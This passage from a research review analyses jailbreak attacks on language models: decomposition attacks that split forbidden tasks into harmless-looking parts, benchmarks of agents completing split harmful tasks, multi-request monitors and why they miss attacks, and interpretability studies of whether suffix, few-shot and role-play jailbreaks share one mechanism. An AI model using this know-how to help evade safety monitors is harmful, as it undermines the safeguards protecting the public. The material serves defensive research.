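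Two other attacks resemble decomposition. In *payload splitting*, the attacker cuts the wording of a request into fragments, puts them all in one prompt and has the model join them up. The model then has the whole request, so its refusal training could still work. In an escalating conversation, the attacker starts with innocent topics and moves step by step towards a forbidden one. The model can see the earlier turns, and the last answers are harmful in themselves. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats Crescendo, a well-known escalating attack, as a forerunner of decomposition and not quite an example of it. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the difference is that no individual answer in a decomposition attack has to be one that the model should withhold.

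Because each part looks harmless, the attacker doesn't need to suppress a refusal, and a filter that reads one input at a time finds nothing to flag. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues more generally that people can use a model without showing it the context, so the model lacks the information it needs to judge misuse.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) names the two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to force a particular forbidden output, as in an ordinary jailbreak, while an *inferential adversary* tries to learn something forbidden from outputs the model is allowed to give. A model that never produced a forbidden output would defeat every security adversary but could still be useful to an inferential one.

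### How harmless questions add up

A single question can be weak evidence of misuse while several together are strong evidence. Suppose that the odds that a user of the toy assistant is secretly making a kite are 1 to 10,000, and that each of the three questions is 100 times likelier to come from a kite-maker than from anyone else. If a monitor knows that one person asked all $n$ questions, Bayes' theorem gives

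$$\frac{\Pr(\text{misuse}\mid n\text{ questions})}{\Pr(\text{ordinary use}\mid n\text{ questions})}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 100^{n}.$$

| Linked questions | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Refusing the first question would turn away a hundred honest people for every kite-maker, so the assistant is right to answer it. By the third question, misuse is nearly certain, even though that question is no more suspicious on its own than the first.

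Multiplying the ratios assumes that the questions are independent within each group of users. Among ordinary users, for example, asking about wood must not make someone more likely to ask about knots. Real questions often aren't independent, because someone building a model boat might well ask about both. Suppose the first question is 100 times likelier from a kite-maker, but each of the next two is only twice as likely once the first is known. Then the odds that someone who asked all three is a kite-maker are 1 to 25, so most of these people are innocent.

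The calculation also depends on linking the questions correctly. If the monitor fails to link one person's questions, the odds stay at 1 to 100 for each. If it wrongly links questions from three innocent people, the same arithmetic gives odds of 100 to 1 that the questions came from someone with harmful intent.

### Weak and strong models together

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the attack could work with real models. They credit a 2023 paper by Glukhov and others with the argument that permitted answers can be combined into a forbidden one. Jones and his coauthors extended this by splitting the work between a strong model and a weak one.

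One experiment used a strong model and a weak model together to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model did the ordinary programming from prompts that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model added it. GPT-4 judged whether each of 300 programs worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, never succeeded by itself because it nearly always refused.

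| Weak model | Alone | Alone, with the task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The middle column is a control in which the weak model did every part. Splitting the task barely helped Llama 2 and made the other two models worse, so the gains in the last column came from the strong model's work. People usually quote Llama 2's jump from 3% to 43%, but Mixtral gained only six points because it could already do a quarter of the tasks.

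Brown and colleagues later objected that newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, don't refuse the example tasks in that paper. An attacker has no reason to split a task that the strong model will do when asked. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that Jones and his co-authors hadn't compared decomposition with established jailbreaks.

### Added help and mere compliance

A model that answers every part has complied, but it may not have helped, since the attacker might have known the answers already. Brown and colleagues call the added help *uplift*, the attack's success rate on a set of harmful tasks $T$ minus the weak model's own:

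$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

Glukhov and colleagues use a finer measure for multiple-choice questions. They compare the probability that the attacker's model gives to the correct answer before the attack, $p_0$, and after it, $p_1$, and define the leaked information as

$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Without the factor $p_1$ in front, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would count the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. With it, the values are 1.98 and 0.02, which makes sense because an attacker who is 0.9% sure of an answer still knows very little. By this measure, their decomposition attack extracted more information on average than PAIR, an automated jailbreak, from models with input and output filters, even when the target had undergone *unlearning*, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

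Uplift is only visible on tasks that are hard for the weak model, and decomposition is only necessary for tasks the strong model refuses. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues therefore generated thousands of questions about misuse and kept those that weak models usually got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused to answer, and whose answers strong models without safeguards agreed on. About 1% passed this filter, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

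The table gives the share of the biology questions answered correctly for five of the seven target models. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which by itself did little better than guessing.

| Target | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
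| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 was the only one of the seven models on which this attack beat the best jailbreak. It also resisted jailbreaks best, as one would expect if training against jailbreaks does little against decomposition. On o3-mini, the attack scored only four points higher than asking the questions directly. Newer models have since replaced all seven. The test had only 50 questions, so each one counts for two points and small differences mean little.

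Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question makes the result worse when a model is willing to answer it directly. They used an older set of questions about hazardous subjects, which strong models rarely refuse. The parts presumably lose some of the original context, and the weak model can make mistakes when it reassembles them. The attack's success elsewhere must therefore come from getting knowledge out of a model that would otherwise refuse, because if splitting a question were simply a good way to think about it, it should have helped here too.

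The same target can provide a lot of uplift to one attacker and none to another. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, answered 73% of the biology questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. GPT-5 did answer this attacker's questions, but its answers made no measurable difference. Llama 3.1 405B went from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, though it started low partly because it refused some questions.

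### Tasks for agents

Attackers have also split up work for agents, which can change files, query databases and send messages as well as answer questions. In an incident that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations and divided the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive security work.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 such tasks. They cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records, and run on real software in a sealed test environment. Each task splits into six parts on average. The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then in parts, erasing the conversation history after each part so that only changes to the environment carried over. They counted a task as completed only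 if it passed every check. Software alone carried out about three-quarters of the checks.

| | Six agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3–96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused at least one part | 5.5–16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed the whole task | at most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Completed the task in parts | 42.7–68.3% | 32.0% |

The six agents include recent ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. If refusals of the six parts were independent, the agents would refuse each part roughly 1% to 3% of the time. Similarly, three separate safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. But the classifiers received only the instructions, while an agent also reads the files and records it works on, which could give it more information.

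Refusals explained few of the remaining failures. When tasks were split into parts, between 68% and 97% of failures occurred because the agent made a mistake or couldn't operate the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 respectively, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A model may therefore have a low success rate on a benchmark like this because it makes mistakes, even if it rarely refuses.

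DecompBench measures compliance better than it measures uplift. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. But they did not give that model the parts, which are easier, and GPT-4o did the planning. A weak model with a good enough plan might have completed some of the tasks.

### What differs between models

Decomposition leaves no harmful-looking request to refuse, so refusal training explains less of the difference between models than it does for the other attacks. The difference could also depend on how good a model's answers are, how often it answers borderline parts, and whether it retains earlier requests.

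Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested the effect of the answering model by keeping the planner and combiner the same. They split 600 harmful aims into five questions each, put the questions to eight models separately, and had four judge models compare the combined results in pairs. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judge models tended to rate the results as more useful when a larger model answered the questions. Their verdicts sometimes differed, and no human experts checked them.

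Larger models did this even though they refused more. The table shows how often some of the models declined a part completely or answered only some of it.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% |

DeepSeek-Chat's results were comparatively harmless, probably because its full refusals left the combiner with gaps. GPT-5.2 withheld some information in nearly a fifth of its answers, but its results still did well in the comparisons. A model can evidently detect that a question is risky, omit the most harmful part of its answer and still supply a useful piece.

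Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why size might increase the risk. Let $R$ be the probability that a model's answers to $k$ parts combine into something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same probability for an ideal model that matches its training data perfectly. If $\Delta$ is the real model's average excess loss on a whole answer, meaning how much worse it predicts such answers than the ideal model does, then

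$$|R-R^*|\le\sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}.$$

As models improve, $\Delta$ shrinks and $R$ must approach $R^*$. The theorem is sound but of little use for real answers, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, and with five parts the right-hand side reaches 1 once $\Delta$ is 0.4. A 400-token answer reaches that $\Delta$ with an excess loss of only 0.001 per token. The bound also allows $R$ to approach $R^*$ from above, in which case better models would be safer. The comparisons within model families are better evidence that size matters.

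How readily models answer the parts is hard to compare between studies because it depends so much on the parts. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts in Brown and colleagues' biology test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, while GPT-5.2 fully refused fewer than 2% of Liao and colleagues' questions. The biology parts must have looked more suspicious, so "harmless-looking" describes some of these attacks better than others. When a model refuses a borderline part, ordinary refusal training is working as intended. A developer could make a model refuse more of these parts, but the model would then also turn away more students and researchers.

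Whether a model has access to earlier requests depends on the service as much as on the model. In DecompBench and in Liao and colleagues' study, the model received each part with no record of the others. Some companies now let their assistants recall earlier chats, which could in principle allow a model to detect that a series of questions is building toward a harmful request, but none of these experiments tested that.

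### Inside the model

Very little work has examined a model's internal activity during a decomposition attack. Brown and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's activations in two dimensions for several kinds of prompt. Jailbreak prompts were near questions that safety-trained models refuse, while the parts of decomposed questions were mostly near questions that models answer.

We would expect this if the model represents the parts as harmless. But plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to two distort distances, and the groups could be separating by wording or subject instead of by harm. The researchers did not test the effect of changing activations. None of the studies discussed here measures the harmfulness and refusal directions on the parts. Both signals would probably be low for a question about bendy wood, and those low readings would be correct. Borderline parts would be more informative,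 since a model might represent them as somewhat harmful and still fail to refuse.

### Monitors that judge several requests

Classifiers that judge one prompt at a time do badly on decomposition attacks, as expected from the argument about single inputs. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of decomposed questions (random guessing gives 0.5). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

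A monitor has more evidence when it can see a user's history. Brown and colleagues kept each user's most suspicious queries and had a language model judge them together. For Llama 3 70B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. But when one query in 100 was harmful, a monitor set to catch 90% of misusers was right about only 13% of the users it flagged. Judging queries singly gave a precision of 1.5%.

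Liao and colleagues' defence searches a bank of past queries for ones that seem to serve the same purpose as the new one, then has a language model judge the group. It doesn't need to know who sent each query. Ordinary text search looks for similar wording, so the researchers trained a small model to match queries by purpose. With five related queries and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the system caught 76.5% of the harmful cases, and 91.2% of the cases it flagged were harmful.

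Those figures would look much worse in ordinary traffic, where misuse is rarer. If half of the test cases were harmful, the figures imply that the system flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if there were 10,000 harmless cases for every harmful one, as in the toy example, the system would flag nearly a thousand harmless cases for every harmful one it caught. The search was also less accurate when the bank contained similar queries from other tasks. Among 50,000 real user queries, the top match belonged to the same task as the new query 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% when the researchers added such queries.

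TwinGate also works without accounts or other user data. One component learns to place questions with the same harmful purpose close together, and another recognises near-copies of earlier questions and repeats the earlier decision. It caught 77% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An attack counts as caught if the system blocks any part of it. The first block came on average between the second and third parts, so the attacker had usually received an answer or two before it. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.2%, someone who made 100 ordinary requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent.

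Language models are too slow and expensive to reread every user's history at every request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, reduced the cost by grouping similar requests from different accounts and calling a language model only when a request or its group looked suspicious enough. They tested this in simulated traffic against an attack that spread a cybersecurity task over many accounts. The attack let a weaker model solve 37% to 40% of a set of hard tasks by directing stronger agents, though it had solved none of them alone. The monitor caught the attack about 30% earlier than a standard one and added almost no delay to around 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

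All of these systems have to store and search what people ask. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention and access as unsolved problems for their own method, and warn that it could block someone by combining their question with unrelated earlier ones. Glukhov and colleagues show mathematically that any defence that limits how much forbidden information leaks must also make the model less useful to honest users.

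The other difficulty is linking requests to people. When Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on a service that couldn't link an attacker's identities, every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. Brown and colleagues suggest that companies could make throwaway accounts harder to open, for example by checking identity or payment details. That would make the links more reliable, but every user would give up some anonymity.

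## Whether the attacks share one internal mechanism

Gradient-suffix, many-shot and decomposition jailbreaks look very different as text, but they could have the same effect inside a model. Some researchers think that most successful jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal for harm or for refusal, and differ only in how they weaken it. Others think that different attacks disrupt different parts of the process that leads to refusal. The disagreement matters for defence because, if the attacks do weaken a shared signal, a method that restored it might also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

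### Jailbreak vectors

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) made the most direct case for a shared mechanism. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. The jailbreaks included adversarial suffixes, role-play, odd formatting rules and prompts with a few examples. Most of the experiments used four older chat models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, and MPT 7B.

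For each type of jailbreak that worked, the researchers computed a *jailbreak vector*. They ran the model on the same request with and without the jailbreak, recorded the activations $a$ at the end of the instruction in a middle layer, and averaged the difference over a set $D$ of 282 requests:

$$v_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[a(x\text{ with jailbreak }j)-a(x)\big].$$

The vector describes how the jailbreak moves the model's representation of a request. If two attacks work the same way, their vectors should point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

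Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive similarity, and the averages for the four models ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The vector for GCG suffixes was also similar to the others, even though those suffixes are gibberish and most of the other prompts are readable.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because all the vectors start from the same point, the average plain request. If that point and the averages for two jailbreaks are equally far apart, the two jailbreak vectors meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the attacks share nothing except that both move the request somewhere else. As a control, Ball and colleagues built another vector from requests translated into Italian, which mostly failed as a jailbreak. This vector was much less similar to the rest, though the gap was smaller in MPT. But a translated request may stay close to the original,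 which would also lower the similarity.

### Using one attack's vector to block another

An intervention gives better evidence. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers took 20 successful prompts that they had not used to build its vector. They then subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn from the model's activations and checked whether the attacks still worked. The attack success rate before subtraction was therefore 100%.

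| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% | not built |
| Few-shot prompt | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Average of all jailbreak vectors | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| The same, without the harmfulness direction | 48.0% | 39.7% | 29.6% | 6.6% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The GCG vector blocked every attack in the three models where the researchers could build one. A random vector of the same length blocked 29% to 43% of attacks, sometimes because the model stopped addressing the question. Most of the jailbreak vectors' effect is therefore specific to those vectors, which usually produced a proper refusal.

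However, subtracting one attack's vector can block another attack even when the two work differently. In the toy assistant, the diamond-kite question has the vector (5, 4), whose projection onto the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) is 6.2. Suppose attack A moves this vector to (5, 0) and attack B moves it to (0, 4). Each attack cuts the projection to about 3. The attacks' own vectors are the shifts they cause, (0, −4) and (−5, 0), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of zero. Subtracting A's vector from B's result gives (0, 8), whose projection is 6.4, so the assistant refuses again. The subtraction blocks B by pushing towards refusal, without undoing B's shift.

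Ball and colleagues ran a test that partly addresses this problem. They computed a harmfulness direction, the average difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, and removed it from every jailbreak vector. In the toy example, A's vector without the refusal direction would not block B at all.

The vectors stayed nearly as similar to one another as before. This sounds like proof that harmfulness has little to do with what the attacks share, but the arithmetic is misleading. If two vectors have similarity $\rho$ to each other, and $c_j$ and $c_k$ to the harmfulness direction, then removing that direction changes their similarity to

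$$\rho'=\frac{\rho-c_jc_k}{\sqrt{(1-c_j^2)(1-c_k^2)}}.$$

If $\rho=0.6$ and $c_j=c_k=-0.4$ (invented values), both vectors clearly point away from the harmfulness direction, but removing that direction only lowers their similarity to $0.44/0.84$, or about 0.52. The harmfulness direction accounts for only 16% of each vector's squared length, so most of what the vectors share lies in other directions. Some of that may be unrelated to safety. For instance, most jailbreaks add text and extra instructions to a request, and a model probably represents those additions too.

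A small part of a vector can still have most of the effect on refusal. With the harmfulness direction removed, the vectors left 30% to 48% of attacks working on the Vicuna and Qwen models, up from less than 3%. They still blocked 17 to 32 percentage points more attacks than random vectors did, so they seem to share something else that matters too. On MPT, removing the direction made almost no difference, and jailbreaks had lowered the harmfulness signal much less than on the other models, so whatever the attacks share there is mostly not this direction.

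The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal also didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. The largest drops came from prompts that buried the request among harmless writing tasks, but those prompts weren't the most successful. On Qwen, a persona prompt caused a much smaller drop but succeeded about 96% of the time.

What this harmfulness direction measures is somewhat uncertain. Ball and colleagues built it in essentially the same way as Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction, and checked it by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding either their own harmfulness direction or their own refusal direction could do that, so the jailbreaks may have lowered the recognition of harm, the tendency to refuse, or both. A second version of the direction, averaged over the whole instruction, gave similar but mostly weaker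 results.

Subtracting jailbreak vectors to block attacks also lowered scores on a standard knowledge test, by up to 2.8 points on Vicuna and MPT and by 16 points on Qwen, the model where the blocking worked best. Some of Qwen's near-perfect result may therefore come from a subtraction strong enough to disrupt the model generally.

The researchers repeated the test on three Llama models that resist jailbreaks better, though with only two or three attack types and at most 50 prompts per model. On Llama 2 13B, jailbreak vectors blocked every attack, while 80% of attacks still worked with random vectors and 58% with jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness direction. The pattern holds in at least one model with stronger refusal training.

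### Comparing success rates in one study

The same study is one of the few to test GCG and attacks related to the other two on the same requests, with the same judges.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, suffix fitted to each request and model | 86% | 86% | 59% | 13% |
| GCG, one suffix for every request | 3% | 37% | 24% | 50% |
| Few-shot prompt | 93% | 97% | 86% | 99% |
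| Payload splitting | 67% | 78% | 86% | 74% |

The models don't come in the same order in every row, so they can't each have a single level of resistance to jailbreaks. MPT resisted fitted suffixes best and the few-shot prompt worst. It was also the most vulnerable to the single fixed suffix, so its 13% for fitted suffixes can't mean that it is robust to suffixes in general. Perhaps the suffix search worked poorly on it.

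Ranking models by their vulnerability to each attack doesn't show whether the attacks share a mechanism, because two attacks could lower the same signal but differ in how effectively they lower it in a given model.

Some of the numbers also overstate harm. When the researchers read Qwen's replies to payload splitting, they found that the model often only repeated the question. MPT did the same, and they excluded payload splitting from the blocking tests on both models. On Llama 3 8B, the few-shot prompt scored 100% for the same reason. Two models rated each reply and the higher rating counted, so a mistake by either was enough to record a success. The researchers checked the blocking tests by hand, which makes those results more reliable than this table.

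The attacks in the last two rows fall outside the families compared here. The few-shot prompt has a handful of examples and some instructions about format, while a many-shot jailbreak has hundreds of examples. In tests by Anil and colleagues, eight examples almost never got Claude 2.0 to help with malicious requests. The few-shot prompt's 93% on Vicuna 13B is therefore probably due more to its instructions, or to Vicuna, than to the slow accumulation of evidence that drives a many-shot attack. Payload splitting, unlike a decomposition attack, still gives the model the whole forbidden request. Ball and colleagues warn that many-shot attacks may work through quite different processes.

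### Attention heads for refusing and agreeing

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, also reports a common pattern, but its measurements differ considerably between attacks. It examined seven jailbreaks on five Llama and Vicuna models. GCG was the only gradient-based attack. The paper classifies one other attack, DeepInception, as demonstration-based, but that attack hides the request inside nested stories and has no example dialogues, so it isn't a small version of a many-shot jailbreak.

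He and colleagues first trained probes on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, keeping 30% of the pairs for testing. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from roughly the tenth of its 32 layers onward. When applied to jailbreak prompts, the probes classified most of them as harmless in the first ten layers, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks deceive the model. This is weak evidence, because the probes are least accurate in those layers. The later layers are more informative, and the attacks differed there. In the last layer, DeepInception still looked harmless, but PAIR and AutoDAN, two attacks that rewrite prompts automatically, looked harmful.

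GCG fell in between. The researchers converted the vectors in each layer into next-word probabilities with the matrix the model applies after its last layer. In one GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five likeliest words in the later layers, and "Sure" became clearly more likely only near the end. For a DeepInception prompt, no refusal word appeared at any stage.

To find out which parts of the model produce those words, the researchers gave each component $c$ a refusal score. If $F_c(x)$ is the vector that the component adds at the end of prompt $x$, and $u_w$ is the column of the output matrix for word $w$, then the score in Llama 2 7B is

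$$\langle F_c(x),u_{\text{Sorry}}\rangle-\langle F_c(x),u_{\text{Sure}}\rangle.$$

A positive score means the component directly favours "Sorry". Only a few components had large scores. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement on harmless ones. The table shows each head's activity, scaled so that the refusal head's is 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's is 1 on harmless requests.

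| Prompt (Llama 2 7B) | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Harmful request, no attack | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, to different degrees, but their table supports a weaker claim. GCG left the refusal head at full strength (0.9997 before rounding) and also activated the agreement head. With DeepInception, both heads behaved almost as they do for a harmless request. GPTFuzz, which mutates prompt templates, reduced the refusal head's activity but barely activated the agreement head. The three attacks seem to shift the balance between refusal and agreement in different ways.

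The GCG result may be compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix lowered the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B to the level of harmless requests, although the two seem to conflict. The refusal score covers one head and counts only its direct contribution to the choice between two words, while the refusal direction adds up contributions from the whole model. The two results also come from different models. In the other four models that He and colleagues tested, GCG did lower the refusal head's activity, to between 0.73 and 0.99. For Llama 2 7B, though, the head scores suggest that a suffix can succeed by adding a strong push to agree while part of the refusal mechanism is still active.

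Prompts that the probe scored as more harmless also tended to activate the agreement head more and the refusal head less, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the five models. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the two words for scoring the heads.

They also followed the two signals word by word through the replies, using one example of each attack. The refusal head was very active at the start of the reply to a plain harmful request, but never became active with DeepInception. With AutoDAN, the head fired and the model wrote a refusal, but then the signal faded and the model answered anyway. This is a clear case of failure at the third of the four places where a safeguard can fail, where refusal begins and something overrides it. If they had measured the signals only before the first word, the safeguard would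 have appeared to work.

### The harmfulness-refusal plane

Chua and colleagues provide the best evidence that attacks differ in mechanism. Their method plots each prompt by the strength of its harmfulness and refusal signals. Plain harmful requests are high on both, and harmless ones are low on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona attack, a rewording attack and an attack disguised as programming landed in three different regions of the plot. Only the programming attack landed near the harmless requests, which suggests that the other two did not work simply by making the request look harmless.

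None of the three attacks belongs to the families compared here. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, but that analysis measured only the refusal signal, so nobody has placed GCG on this plane.

An attack's position also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the programming attack again overlapped with harmless requests, but the persona and rewording attacks, which contrasted sharply in Llama, both kept moderate to high values on both axes.

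The reworded requests also had a negative harmfulness signal in nearly every layer of both models, below that of ordinary harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording makes a request resemble educational material. Alternatively, the harmfulness axis may partly track writing style, since they built it from blunt one-line harmful instructions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in much more than harm. Kwon's similar problem with alarming words, described earlier, shows that such differences can seriously distort this kind of direction.

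As described earlier, both signals returned under the persona and rewording attacks once the reply had begun, which put these replies in the same region as other harmful replies. Replies under the programming attack had weaker signals and stayed outside that region. An attack that looks distinctive while the model reads the prompt can therefore look ordinary once the model is writing the answer.

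Chua and colleagues used these signals in a training method, also called HARC, that penalises a model when a harmful request fails to activate both directions or a harmless one activates either. Averaged over four attacks, the success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B, while the models' general abilities hardly changed. The programming attack's success rate fell least, from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama, presumably because the attack activates neither direction and so leaves the training little signal to strengthen. If every jailbreak worked through the same internal mechanism, the training should have been about equally effective against all of them.

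### Probes that fail on new attacks

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a probe trained to detect some of them should also detect others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,800 prompts: 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and in 35 attack formats. The formats included GCG and several few-example prompts, one of which used five dialogues in the style of a many-shot attack. The models were Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

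The probes used activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear and drew a flat boundary between successes and failures. Others were small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries and detect combinations of features. On attacks the probes had been trained on, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for Qwen and Gemma.

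The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Results were consistently better for the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, so its jailbreaks may have had weaker safeguards to get past. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt, many of them nonlinear.

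The probes may have transferred poorly partly because the attacks had very different success rates. On the Mistral model, for instance, the median attack succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could do well on familiar attacks by detecting each one's format and associating it with that attack's success rate. This would not help with a new format, and if the new format resembled an attack that usually fails, the probe would do worse than chance. Poor transfer to new attacks therefore doesn't prove that the attacks use different mechanisms.

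The steering results are harder to explain in this way. The researchers changed the models' activations until a probe predicted that the attack would fail, and the models then gave fewer harmful answers. Steering in the other direction produced more harmful answers. The nonlinear probes worked better than the linear ones for both purposes, and as a defence they beat a brief round of safety training on the same data. At least some of the features the probes found therefore affect the outcome. But the nonlinear probes did not consistently carry over to new attacks better than the linear ones, and Kirch and colleagues say that universal features could exist that their probes could not find.

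### Where the two positions agree

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do, partly because they measured different things. Ball and colleagues measured how each type of jailbreak shifts the model's activations on average, while Kirch and colleagues tried to predict which individual prompts would succeed. Both results would follow if jailbreaks all shifted activations in roughly the same direction but the success of any one prompt depended on details specific to its format.

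Jailbreaks can also weaken the same internal connection by different means, as role-play and GCG suffixes appear to do with the connection between the request and the chat-template tokens just before the reply. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* compared matched harmful and harmless requests inside four role-play framings, in models from three families. The internal difference between the two remained strong at the request, but at the template tokens it shrank and its direction changed slightly. When the researchers added the missing difference back at those tokens, refusal returned, which is good evidence that the loss helped cause the jailbreak. GCG suffixes also act at the template tokens, but by dominating attention, which handwritten jailbreaks did less in Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison.

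Even role-play jailbreaks have more than one cause. The researchers added and removed the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions separately, and found that a part with little effect by itself could matter a great deal when the others were present. Role-play may therefore be too broad a category to have a single mechanism, and jailbreaks in general are a broader category still.

The evidence is stronger for a shared stage after refusal has failed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers but not to do ordinary tasks. They set 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Harmful answers became much less common, while most other abilities changed little. The effect carried over between subjects;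 for example, removing weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen weights did not have this effect.

Orgad and colleagues tested the altered models under eight jailbreaks and report similar reductions under all except training on harmful examples. The eight included GCG and a real many-shot attack, and no other study here tests both on the same models. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so more frequent refusals can't explain the whole effect.

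This shows that very different attacks depend on some of the same internal components to produce their answers, but not that they defeat the safeguard in the same way. Removing whatever the toy assistant needs to write kite instructions would make every kite jailbreak fail, even those that got past its refusal in unrelated ways. Training on a few harmful examples largely restored the models' harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge was still there.

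The evidence favours the view that adversarial suffixes share an effect with other jailbreaks, weakening refusal relative to agreement, but that the cause is at least partly specific to suffixes. Many-shot prompts may well share this effect. The study of their activations described earlier found that adding examples moved a request steadily towards the region of harmless requests, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But no study here computes a jailbreak vector for a true many-shot prompt, or places one on the harmfulness-refusal plane.

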